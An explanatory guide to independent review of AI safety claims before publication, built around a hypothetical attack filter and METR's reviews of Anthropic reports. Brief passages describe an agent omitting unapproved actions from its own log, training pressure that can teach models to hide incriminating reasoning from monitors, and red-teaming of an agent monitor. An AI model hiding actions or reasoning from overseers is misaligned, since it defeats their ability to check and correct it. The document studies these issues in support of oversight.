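# Independent human review of AI safety and governance claims before publication

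## What is reviewed, and why before publication

In independent human review of AI safety claims, an outside person checks what a developer is about to publish about an AI safety tool. The reviewer compares each statement with the evidence behind it and can require the developer to narrow the statement or hold it back. The review covers the text, so a reviewer who runs code or reads logs does so only to find out whether the evidence supports a particular statement.

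A safety tool is software meant to make AI systems safer or to show that they are governed, such as a filter, a monitor, a test suite or an audit log. A safety claim is a published statement that a tool or model is safe, effective, controlled or compliant. A release gate is a check that a text must pass before publication. The independent reviewer carries out this check and is someone who did not make the tool or write the claims about it and does not gain from a favourable verdict.

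In a hypothetical case, a developer has built a filter that blocks prompts that look like attacks before they reach AI agents (AI systems that take actions, such as sending email or running code). The draft announcement reads: "Blocks 98% of attacks with under 1% false alarms, has never let an agent cause harm, and is ready for production." In testing, the filter blocked 490 of 500 attack prompts and wrongly blocked 8 of 1,000 ordinary ones. No agent took a harmful action in 300 test sessions. The developer tried ten configurations, reported only the best, and has no data from deployment.

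The arithmetic is correct, since 490 of 500 is 98% and 8 of 1,000 is 0.8%. Someone who checked only the numbers would pass the announcement and miss the problem in the wording around them.

### Measurements and conclusions

"The filter blocked 490 of 500 test prompts" is a descriptive claim because it reports a measurement, while "ready for production" is a normative claim because it judges something good enough for a decision. A count of blocked prompts is not enough to establish the normative claim, because somebody also has to decide how many missed attacks are tolerable. Ten misses in 500 might be acceptable for an agent that drafts meeting notes but unacceptable for one that moves money.

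*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for telling normative claims from descriptive ones. The rule was written for papers about the most capable general-purpose models at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, but it applies to a filter with little difficulty. A claim is normative if the paper's abstract, conclusion or policy discussion uses it to argue for a deployment decision, that a threshold has been crossed or that a safeguard is adequate. A score that isn't used for any of these purposes is descriptive. A score of 98% is therefore a measurement when it appears in an appendix table, but the draft announcement puts it in the same sentence as "ready for production", so the reviewer has to judge it as a premise for a recommendation.

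A developer could get around a strict reading of the rule by deleting "is ready for production" and keeping the 98% in the headline. The wording would then be descriptive, but buyers would take the claim exactly as they did before. Another part of the definition that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose judges a claim by how people are reasonably likely to use it, regardless of intent. When the two tests give different results for a product announcement, likely use seems the better guide, since hardly anyone advertises a block rate just to report the number.

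Even the half of the draft that seems descriptive claims more than was measured. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, suggests asking what someone is claiming, what they actually tested, and what evidence makes the claim valid given that test. The claim "blocks 98% of attacks" is about attacks in general, but the test covered 500 prompts, and the draft gives no evidence that the result on those prompts holds for other attacks.

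Vishwarupe and colleagues also argue that researchers publish less evidence for more consequential claims, which they call an "evidential inversion". For an ordinary image-recognition result, researchers tend to release the code, the model weights and a fixed test set. For a pass rate on a safety benchmark, they often give only a summary statistic, and for a conclusion about systemic risk, they provide almost no traceable method. Vishwarupe and colleagues based this ranking partly on their own judgement, informed by published transparency scores, and did not count claims.

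### Claims that rest on records

Governance claims, such as "every action is logged" and "complies with the law", are safety claims about how an organisation controls a system. The evidence for them is a set of records rather than a test score.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a hypothetical example in which a firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao wants four things specified before anyone opens a log: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes each one, and the rule for turning records into a verdict. The firm's statement then becomes the claim that whenever the agent emailed an attachment to an outside address in March, it complied with version 3 of the firm's policy P-7. This claim is much narrower than the original, and a reviewer can check it. The verdict is "supported",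 "contradicted" or, if a necessary record is missing, "undecidable".

Who writes the records matters a great deal. In the example, the agent's log is digitally signed, each entry is mathematically tied to the one before, and the whole log passes verification. The log lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway, which another team runs, lists four. The signature authenticates the entries in the log but can't show whether any are missing.

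Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories of March in which the agent's log is identical. In one, every email had its approval. In the other, the agent sent one more email without approval and left it out of the log. A reviewer who reads only that log has the same evidence in both cases and so must reach the same verdict, but "supported" would be false in the second. No number of signatures therefore justifies "supported" unless some independent record would have revealed the extra email. Contradicting the claim takes only one email without approval, provided the record of approvals is complete. The proof assumes that the independent records are accurate and that the agent's team cannot alter them, which a reviewer would have to confirm for a real firm. The argument fits an experiment that Zhao cites, in which a tamper-evident log that an agent's own software kept about itself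 flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log outside that software flagged all 28.

The claim "complies with the law" needs to be split into factual and legal parts before a reviewer can check it properly. Zhao treats legal compliance as a separate judgement from whether the records support a stated policy. Article 12 of the EU AI Act, for instance, requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events, but it does not specify which records would be enough to verify a given claim. A reviewer can establish that a log exists and what it covers, but a lawyer needs to judge whether that satisfies the statute. The published sentence should distinguish the reviewer's findings from the legal judgement.

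Public documents are a poor substitute for a company's internal records. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scores 16 companies on how well their publicly disclosed behaviour matches promises from 2023. The average score was 52%. On the promise to secure model weights, the files that make up a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may have kept its promise but published nothing about it, and an outsider has no way to tell.

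### Reviewing, testing and auditing

Checking a developer's claims differs from testing its system or auditing the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true and "evaluation" for measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. The audits it proposes combine the two across a whole company, with deep access to non-public information.

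With the filter, a reviewer checks whether the test results support the announcement. A tester ignores the announcement and writes new attacks. An auditor would ask who at the company can switch the filter off and how managers decided it was ready to ship. Brundage and colleagues favour this wide view because risk comes from software, hardware and governance acting together, so a sound test of one component can still mislead readers about the whole system.

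METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, a web page from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists these kinds of work under separate headings: "Reviews of AI developers' risk assessments", "Model evaluation reports", and its own risk assessment exercises. In October 2026 METR described a test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents and found new vulnerabilities. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR made its own assessment of the risks from agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which is much closer to an audit. Unlike either of these, a review can find the evidence for a conclusion inadequate even when the reviewer agrees with the conclusion. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that a particular risk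 was very low, but found that the evidence in the company's report did not establish this.

A favourable review covers only the claims in the announcement, so it certifies less than people may assume. A reviewer could do the job properly and still miss a weakness in the filter that has no bearing on those claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues make the same point about their own proposal, under which a conference would vouch for the evidence behind a claim but would not certify the model as safe. The advantage of such a narrow review is that it takes less work than an audit, so more developers could use it. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that third-party audits take weeks to months, and a small developer with one filter and one paragraph to publish is unlikely to commission one.

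### How many published claims can an outsider check?

The evidence so far suggests that outsiders can validate few of developers' claims using only the information released with them. *From Claim to Check*, a paper by Chaudhury at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, audited 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers. It used a purpose-built, six-field rubric that grades how reproducible a claim is, and found that 21% of the claims, about 13, were directly verifiable.

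Chaudhury found three main causes of failure: ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of the test protocol, and lack of access to the evaluation setting. The draft announcement for the filter has all three. "Attacks" could mean almost anything, the text omits which configuration produced the 98%, and outside readers cannot obtain the 500 prompts. The developer can easily fix the wording and the protocol description before publication by writing down information it already has. Access is harder to provide because publishing the prompts might help attackers.

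The 21% figure is a rough estimate, and Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept. Thirteen out of 61 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13% to 33% if the claims are independent, but on average nearly four came from each document, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The sample also mixes claims about performance and reliability with claims about safety, and a stricter or looser rubric would change the figure. A claim that is "not directly verifiable" may still be true.

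A larger study, Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, gives a higher figure but the same general picture. It used a three-point scale to grade 412 claims from 68 model cards (the summary sheets that developers publish with a model) and 24 reports from HELM, a public benchmarking project. It rated 38.1% of the claims well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. "Well supported" and "directly verifiable" are different standards, so the two headline percentages measure different things. The result for safety claims is more useful here, because the evidential inversion would predict it.

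### Why the check comes first

People act on a safety claim once it is published, often without the means to check it. Brundage and colleagues note that many organisations lack the in-house expertise to evaluate advanced AI systems, and that less cautious developers can make similar claims to careful ones at lower cost. A buyer who sees an unchecked claim to block "98% of attacks" next to a competitor's lower, properly qualified figure will probably choose the product claiming 98%. Regulators also draw on published work. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the EU's AI Office treats peer-reviewed research as an input to technical standards. Other researchers will cite the block rate and compare their own filters with it. A correction two months later will reach some of these people, but only after the buyer has signed the contract.

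Correction after publication is still useful, and some researchers want conferences to set up a dedicated track for refutations. Vishwarupe and colleagues present their scheme as acting earlier, so that fewer claims need refuting. Early review can also change the text. For example, Anthropic revised a report on sabotage by its models before releasing it, in response to the criticisms in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

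Developers also have a selfish reason to want this review. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, warn that new US state laws require companies to produce transparency reports, training-data summaries and incident disclosures, and that others may compare these with what the company tells customers, investors and the public. Discrepancies expose the company to lawsuits and regulatory action. If a reviewer finds one in a draft, the company can correct it before publication.

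The usual objection to checks before release, that they slow things down and favour large firms, is a strong one against licensing a system but much weaker against reviewing the claims made about it. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, says developers should have to prove that their systems perform as claimed, but it also records the worry that mandatory certification or licensing would entrench incumbents. If only claims were reviewed, the developer could release the filter tomorrow with the sentence "blocked 490 of 500 test prompts" and a description of the test. Some burden remains, since a two-person company still has to find a reviewer and wait for an answer.

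A harder problem is that a review's verdict goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes, and the same applies to a claim about a filter. Passing review therefore covers only one version of the filter and one wording of the announcement.

### The reviewer's questions

For the filter, the reviewer's work comes down to seven questions, in this order:

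1. Who is the reviewer, who pays, and what may the reviewer see and block?
2. What exactly does the announcement claim, and which piece of evidence stands behind each claim?
3. Do the caveats bring "attacks" and "never" down to what 500 prompts and 300 sessions can support?
4. What happened with the nine configurations that the developers left out?
5. Can someone else get 490 out of 500 without the developers' help?
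6. What must remain unknown while there is no production evidence, meaning records of how the filter behaved in real use?
7. May the developer publish the sentence, and in what words?

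## Choosing the reviewer and agreeing the terms

The developer of the filter and the reviewer should agree their terms in writing before the reviewer sees any results. If they wait until the reviewer has found the nine unreported configurations, every open question about access or publication becomes an argument about those configurations. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are an unusually full public record of such terms, because METR describes in an appendix how the two organisations worked together.

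### Who reviews

Most people who understand AI safety tools well enough to review them have some tie to the companies that make them, so the terms have to say which ties disqualify a reviewer. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose rules for a confidential panel of five to seven people, which would examine evidence too sensitive to publish. Academics could join after 24 months without funding from a frontier AI lab (a company that builds the most capable models). Staff of national AI safety institutes could also join, as could researchers from evaluation organisations such as METR, provided no single frontier lab supplies most of the organisation's funding. Industry researchers could advise where the panel lacks expertise, but could not vote.

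Stricter rules would apply to each submission. A panel member would have to step aside if they had co-written a paper with the submitters in the past five years, or had a funding relationship with the submitters' organisation in the past 24 months. They would also have to step aside if they owned shares in the organisation, other than through an ordinary index fund, or if an immediate relative worked there. Members would declare such ties in writing at the start of each review cycle and again when they receive a submission.

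These rules are an awkward fit for METR's work with Anthropic. METR lists partnerships with AI developers going back to a March 2023 evaluation of GPT-4 and Claude, and it has tested Anthropic's models many times since. Elsewhere in their paper, Vishwarupe and colleagues word the five-year rule more broadly, to cover any "prior collaboration", which would probably bar METR from reviewing Anthropic at all. But the long relationship helped METR when it reviewed an Anthropic report in spring 2026, because it could draw on confidential material from an earlier review. Vishwarupe and colleagues concede that the pool of qualified reviewers is small and overlaps with the labs, so a strict rule might exclude most of the people who know what to ask.

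The filter's developer can follow the strict rule because many people are able to judge a test on 500 prompts. A university researcher who studies attacks on AI agents and has never worked with the developer would be suitable. The researcher should not be selling a competing filter either. The recusal rules don't cover rivals, who have as much reason to be biased as friends do, although Vishwarupe and colleagues would let authors request a different reviewing institution if the assigned one had an adversarial history with them.

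### Who pays

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to pay the reviewer. Even a two-person company can do this without an outside institution, but a reviewer who hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient. A flat fee, paid before the reviewer gives a verdict, removes any immediate reward for a favourable one. The reviewer may still hope to be hired again, so a developer that makes several announcements a year should change reviewers.

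Someone other than the developer could pay the reviewer. Under the scheme of Vishwarupe and colleagues, the institutions that host the confidential reviews would provide the secure computing and pay the panel members' fees, and the foundation behind NeurIPS would cover the fees if no host could. This keeps the developer's money from influencing the verdict, but it requires a funder who cares about the claim, and few will care about a claim concerning a single filter.

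METR takes no payment for its evaluations and risk assessments, but it accepts model access and free tokens (credit for running the models) from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It uses these for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A company that disliked a review could be slower to share its next model, which would hurt METR because its work depends on seeing models early.

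People disagree about how much this dependence matters. Some would keep reviewers at a distance, as the recusal rules try to do, while others argue that a reviewer without a working relationship sees too little to find the serious problems. METR's record gives some support to the second view. It has published criticism of Anthropic's evidence while relying on Anthropic for access, so the dependence doesn't prevent criticism altogether. It is much harder to tell from outside whether the dependence softens the wording, because nobody can compare METR's text with what a fully independent reviewer would have written from the same documents.

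### What the reviewer may see

The access a developer gives affects what a reviewer can do. For its October 2025 review of a safety argument by Anthropic, METR received the full draft report, including the passages the company planned to redact, and a draft critique by Anthropic's internal review team. METR could also speak to Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, about Apollo's tests of an early version of the model.

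*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review by a six-person team that worked almost entirely from public documents. The team examined Google DeepMind's safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and this one argued that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. The company clarified the main claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The team could publish without relying on the company's goodwill, but it could not establish whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case when deciding to release the model.

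Access to documents is of limited use if the reviewer doesn't know which documents exist. To address this, METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm or deny with a brief explanation. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a relevant capability. Another was that Anthropic had withheld no other information that researchers would consider essential for judging the limits of the model's dangerous autonomous capabilities. METR asked for Anthropic's employees to be able to read the answers, so that someone inside the company might notice a false one.

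The checklist led to at least one correction. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Such pressure can teach a model to keep incriminating reasoning out of the text that monitors read. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but it managed only one interview before publication, so this part of the check was limited. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistency.

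The checklist for the filter is much shorter. The reviewer should receive both sets of test prompts, the logs of the 300 sessions and the code that scored them. The developer should also sign a statement listing every configuration it tried. Without that statement, a reviewer could study the evidence for the best configuration closely and still not learn that the developer had tried nine others.

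When a reviewer relies on confidential information, readers can check less of the review for themselves. In *METR's Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, METR dropped or downgraded several objections after Anthropic privately supplied more information. METR marks these places in the text, so readers can see which judgements rest on trust in METR, but they cannot tell whether the private information deserved the weight METR gave it.

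### Who controls publication of the verdict

A developer that shares confidential material has a fair reason to read the review before publication, since the reviewer might reveal a trade secret or a way around a safety filter. The terms have to let the developer protect such information without letting it suppress unfavorable findings.

METR signed a nondisclosure agreement with Anthropic, and Anthropic examined two METR reviews before publication. For the October 2025 review, METR had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check only for leaks of confidential information and would not judge the conclusions. Anthropic made no changes. The terms were worse in spring 2026, when METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI systems automating research. According to *METR's Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic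 had a general right to veto publication because the two organisations were still piloting the process. Anthropic did not use the veto and redacted nothing. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

A veto can do damage even if the company never uses it. Readers see only the reviews the company allowed, so they cannot tell whether a run of mild reviews means that the company's reports are sound or that it blocked the harsh reviews. The filter's announcement has the same defect because it reports only one of ten configurations. A reviewer who knows about the veto may also tone down the draft to avoid it, and readers could not tell this from any published record.

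One of METR's terms with Anthropic limited the problem by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report. If the review had not appeared, outsiders could have asked why. This is a small concession for a developer, and any reviewer who has to accept a veto should insist on it.

METR obtained better terms for its assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. The companies approved which confidential evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control over the public report. METR also stated in the report that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. The filter's developer could copy both terms by keeping the right to delete the text of individual attack prompts and letting the reviewer say whether the deletions affected the verdict.

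### When the work starts

METR began its first official review on 20 August 2025 and dated the finished text 28 October, about ten weeks later. Between those dates, Anthropic revised its report several times. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists 3 and 9, although some of these are new. The report and the review were published together.

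The other reviews came later relative to the documents' publication. METR reviewed two versions of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March 2026. When it posted both reviews on 12 March, it still expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March version. The review of the section on automated research started on 6 March, when that report was already public. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft review on 14 April and the final text on 27 April, and it announced the review on 8 May. By then people had been reading the original wording for weeks. That wording included a survey summary that counted one missing answer as negative.

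None of these arrangements let the reviewer block publication. The October 2025 review came early enough for Anthropic to change its report, which it did, but METR describes no power to delay the report or have a sentence removed. The review of the automated-research section came too late for such changes, and the reviewer had no power to block the section. The only formal right to stop a publication in that arrangement was Anthropic's right to stop the review from being published.

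A review can hold back publication only if someone other than the developer controls the outlet, or if the developer has given up some control in advance. A conference controls its own outlet, so under the proposal by Vishwarupe and colleagues, NeurIPS could ask for revisions and, in bad cases, reject a paper outright. A company publishing on its own website has no such editor, so the filter's developer would have to promise in the contract not to publish before the verdict. In return, the developer needs some protection against a slow reviewer blocking publication without giving reasons, such as a date after which it may publish with a plain statement that the review is unfinished.

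A reviewer who starts early can end up helping to write the text. Some METR staff had given informal feedback, as individuals, on drafts of Anthropic's first report before the official review began. Such feedback probably improves a report, but a reviewer who proposes a sentence and then approves it is partly checking their own work. A reviewer can reduce this problem by explaining what is wrong with a claim and leaving the developer to reword it.

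Readers may also never learn how poor the first draft was. METR handled this well in 2026 by publishing two versions of its review of the automated-research section, one covering the original report and one accounting for the changes Anthropic was expected to make. It recommends that readers use the original version. For the filter, the reviewer could keep the first draft of the announcement on file and list the changes in the published verdict.

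### What a review costs

Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that their confidential panel would spend a total of 40 to 60 hours on each submission, or roughly 6 to 12 hours for each of its five to seven members. A pilot with five papers would take 200 to 300 hours. They would let one reviewer with the right expertise replace the panel when the evidence contains nothing especially dangerous.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a much larger review, in which six people each worked about one day a week for three months. The team puts this at roughly four person-months. At eight hours a day, that is around 600 hours, or ten to fifteen times the panel estimate.

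The two figures differ partly because the jobs are different. The safety case was a long argument about a frontier model, and the team had to learn a formal review method, work out for itself how the model might cause harm, and construct counterarguments. The 40 to 60 hours is also a forecast for a panel that does not exist yet, while the four person-months is a record of completed work. Such forecasts tend to be optimistic, so four person-months is probably the safer guide for reviewing a claim that a frontier model is safe.

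The filter's announcement is a single sentence that rests on a small, fixed body of evidence. One reviewer could plausibly check it in days if the developer provides well-organized material. A review that took four person-months would cost more than many small developers spend on testing, so they would skip it.

### Human and AI reviewers

An AI reviewer is cheap and can answer within the hour, so a developer may reasonably ask why a human reviewer is necessary. Two recent papers cite discouraging results about automated review. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce machine-learning papers, cites one experiment in which AI reviewers were too generous and another in which people found unsupported claims in papers that automated review had accepted. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (Tiltack, Dong and colleagues, 2026)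 proposes PAC-2026, a protocol that ties permission to publish to one exact version of a claim. The paper cites a checker that approved almost every unsupported answer it was given. The original studies all provide real evidence, but each supports a narrower conclusion than a reader might draw from its headline number.

The figures on generosity come from *Agent Laboratory* (2025), a system in which AI agents carry out a research project and write it up. It produced 15 papers using three OpenAI models from 2024. Ten PhD students, reviewing three papers each, gave them an average of 3.8 out of 10, while the automated reviewer gave 6.1. Accepted papers at NeurIPS averaged about 5.9, so the automated reviewer rated the typical paper slightly above that level when the students rated it far below. An earlier version of the same reviewing system had predicted the outcomes of 500 conference submissions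 almost as accurately as people, at 65% against 66%. The models are now old, but the more durable lesson is that this accuracy did not carry over to papers written by AI, which matters because developers increasingly write their announcements with AI.

In *MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026), automated reviewers accepted 10 of 37 AI-written papers, and three people then reviewed each of the 10. The human reviewers reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their evaluations. The abstract describes this figure as a share of the accepted automated reviews, so it is easy to misread as 59% of papers, which is impossible with only 10. The human reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, which may have made them more suspicious. No one reviewed the 27 rejected papers by hand, so the study can't show whether people would have sorted all 37 better than the automated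 reviewers did.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication*, tested a checker that decides whether an AI-generated answer may be published. Human annotators had already compared the 900 test answers with the source documents and found unsupported content in 302. The checker, running on a fairly small model, approved 291 of those 302 and 95.2% of the supported answers, so its approval was almost no evidence that an answer was supported. Of the answers it approved, 33.8% were unsupported, compared with 33.6% of all 900.

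The same model approved far fewer unsupported answers when given a simpler instruction, which asked only whether the evidence supported every factual statement. It approved 41 of the 302 unsupported answers, but also only 66.9% of the supported ones. Readers therefore learn very little from a developer's statement that "an AI reviewer approved the announcement" unless they know what instruction the reviewer was given and how often it rejects what it reviews.

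Newer and larger systems find many more errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, including flipped signs in minor terms, percentages that added up to more than 100, and claims that misrepresented a cited work. The best system in astrophysics caught 71% of the errors, and the best in machine learning caught 81%. Most systems had a false alarm rate below 10%. Errors in reasoning may be harder to catch. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 115 papers, each with one altered finding, result or conclusion. The best reviewer listed in the comparison caught 27%, and three others caught between 15% and 21%. Those systems ran on weaker models, so the type of error doesn't fully explain the gap between the two studies. Some of the missed errors were in the system's working log but not in its final review.

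Human reviewers also miss many errors. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, papers with nine major planted errors each. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors, or 29%, in the first paper and did little better on two later papers. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, reviewed the research and concluded that training reviewers may slightly improve error detection.

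The gap between 29% and 81% doesn't show that AI systems find errors better than people do. The medical reviewers were looking for flaws in study design, and someone who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list the other eight. Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors with a definite location and tested no human reviewers. Still, these numbers don't support the idea that people are reliably better at spotting mistakes in a text.

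Studies of accept-or-reject decisions support the same conclusion. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), an automated reviewer scored 69% and people scored 66% on a measure that weights accepted and rejected papers equally. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), three recent models agreed with the official decision on 66% to 80% of 100 conference submissions. But predicting a committee's decision is a poor substitute for checking a claim, because committees also reward novelty and good writing.

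The better reasons for using a human reviewer concern independence. In the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, three leading models given the same instruction differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of planted errors they caught. A developer who chooses the model can choose a lenient one, or run a strict one until it approves, and then publish only the approval. The filter's developer has already done something similar with its ten configurations. An outside reviewer can refuse an appointment on those terms. They can also question employees and sign a verdict that others will hold against them if it proves careless.

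The reviewer should use AI heavily. It is good at comparing every number in an announcement with the test logs, which people do badly when they are tired. Salunkhe and colleagues used an AI grader that read logs and recalculated results from saved outputs. Its verdicts on whether a result had been reproduced agreed with those of human graders at an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For the filter, the reviewer should pick the model, write the instruction and disclose every run. Neither a person nor a model would detect the nine missing configurations from the announcement alone, so a generous right of access will probably matter more than the choice between a person and a model.

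### What law and voluntary commitments require

The main legal duties apply to the makers of very large models. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both set a threshold for the computing used to train a model, at 10²⁵ operations for the EU's systemic-risk category and 10²⁶ for California. A small company that sells a filter and trains no such model falls outside both.

Even above the thresholds, the rules mostly cover model testing and leave the review of published claims to the companies. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to evaluate their models with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign voluntarily to show compliance, adds a commitment to use independent external evaluators. It exempts models that are similarly safe to one already assessed, and companies that searched early but found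 nobody qualified. Because so few reviewers are qualified, a company could use the second exception quite often.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, relies on disclosure. A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risk. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also report the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A company could apparently comply by reporting that it used none. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

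Anthropic's April 2026 policy, as Vishwarupe and colleagues describe it, commits the company to publishing risk reports with few redactions and giving external reviewers private versions. But the commentator thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, had the authority to request an external review of the August 2026 report and had not done so. Requiring a review before publication would take that decision away from people close to the company.

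The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluation organisations, has published a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party assessments. The standard binds only those who adopt it, but the filter's developer and reviewer could write it into their contract. Only that contract would oblige either of them to go through with the review.

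## Listing every claim and tracing it to its evidence

Once the developer and the reviewer have agreed their terms, the reviewer needs a claim register, which is a list of every claim the developer is about to make. Each claim has its own entry, which either points to its evidence or records that there is none. Without a register, a reviewer will tend to check whatever the developer documented best. For the filter, that is the test counts, and the reviewer may never get to the claim that it is "ready for production".

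### Building the register

The developer should draft a register, since its staff know where the files are. The reviewer should separately list the claims in every text the developer plans to publish, and the two can then merge their lists. Besides the announcement, the texts may include a research paper, the README (the introductory file that comes with a tool's code), charts and sales pages. Sales pages need especially careful reading, because the people who write them may never have seen the test results.

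Some claims are implied rather than stated. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026), a set of templates on a personal website, counts a table or scorecard as a safety claim if it invites readers to infer that a risk is under control. Similarly, a chart showing fewer successful attacks after a customer installed the filter would imply that the filter caused the drop. The reviewer should write out the implied claim, enter it in the register and ask the developer whether they meant to make it.

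A written sentence, by contrast, can hold several claims. The reviewer should split a sentence wherever one part could be true while another is false. The filter's announcement, for example, makes at least five claims in 21 words.

Each entry starts with an identifier, for use in later comments, and the claim's exact wording. The wording should be copied because people fix a claim's flaws when they summarise it. For example, a reviewer who records "98% of attacks" as "98% block rate in testing" has added a qualification that the original lacks. The next two fields are the type of claim, descriptive or normative, and its scope, meaning which system the developer tested and under what conditions. The evidence field should name a file and a place in it, because a reader can't find a result from "internal testing" alone.

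The last three fields are the caveats, the owner and the status. The owner is a person who can answer questions about the claim and has authority to change it. Without an owner, a line from an old slide can remain after a review because nobody feels entitled to cut it.

Samadi recommends deciding what a claim is about, and how broadly it applies, before looking at the evidence. Otherwise, a reviewer who has just read a log of 500 prompts will take "attacks" to mean only those 500 prompts, while customers will read the word more broadly.

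### The filter's register

The register for the announcement looks like this before the reviewer has rerun anything:

| ID | Exact wording | Type | Scope | Evidence and location | Caveats | Owner | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | "Blocks 98% of attacks" | Descriptive | One configuration, 500 attack prompts | Attack test log: 490 of 500 | 95% interval about 96.4% to 98.9%; best of ten configurations | Test engineer | Too broad: covers all attacks |
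| F2 | "under 1% false alarms" | Descriptive | One configuration, 1,000 ordinary prompts | Ordinary-prompt log: 8 of 1,000 | 95% interval about 0.4% to 1.6% | Test engineer | Too strong: true rate could exceed 1% |
| F3 | "with" | Descriptive | The configuration behind F1 and F2 | Settings files for both tests | True only if both tests used the same settings | Test engineer | Open |
| F4 | "has never let an agent cause harm" | Descriptive | 300 test sessions | Session logs: no harmful action | No records of real use; no sessions without the filter | Test engineer | Too broad: covers all use |
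| F5 | "is ready for production" | Normative | Missing: which agents, which tasks | None | No deployment data; no agreed limit on missed attacks | Product manager | Unsupported |

The interval in F1 shows how far chance alone could have moved the block rate. It is calculated with Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions. Roughly, it contains the true block rates that would make 490 blocks out of 500 an unsurprising result, if the prompts were independent draws from a single pool of attacks. It doesn't account for the developer picking the best of ten configurations, which probably raised the measured rate.

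The interval for F2 runs up to 1.6%, so the developer can't yet state that the false-alarm rate is under 1%. The developer can state that the filter wrongly blocked 0.8% of the ordinary test prompts.

The word "with" gets its own entry because it means that one version of the filter achieves both figures. A filter can usually block more attacks if its makers accept more false alarms. A developer could take the block rate from a strict setting and the false-alarm rate from a lenient one, and each figure would be true even if no single setting achieved both.

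"Never let" in F4 also implies that the filter prevented harm, but the developer would also have seen 300 sessions without harm if the agents had ignored every attack on their own. Sessions with the filter switched off would help show whether the filter made a difference.

### The claim inventory proposed for NeurIPS

Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS to require a similar list, which they call a claim inventory. Authors would list each safety claim in their paper, along with its scope, the materials needed to evaluate it and how openly they can share those materials. They would also record what makes the claim uncertain, such as changes between the tested model and the released one.

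The materials a reviewer needs depend on the claim. To check "our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts", a reviewer needs the prompts, the procedure for judging the answers, the scoring rubric and the model's version identifier. For a claim that training cut toxic outputs by 80%, authors would also have to identify the version of the model from before that training, because nobody can check a reduction without the starting point.

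The inventory would come with five new questions on the conference's author checklist. The first asks whether the paper makes a safety claim about a frontier model, and only authors who answer yes face the other four. If the authors answer no but a reviewer finds such a claim, the reviewer alerts the area chair, who oversees a group of papers. The fifth question asks for confidence intervals or another measure of uncertainty on every numerical safety claim. The filter's announcement would not meet this requirement. Vishwarupe and colleagues expect the first question to take minutes and a full inventory to take several hours.

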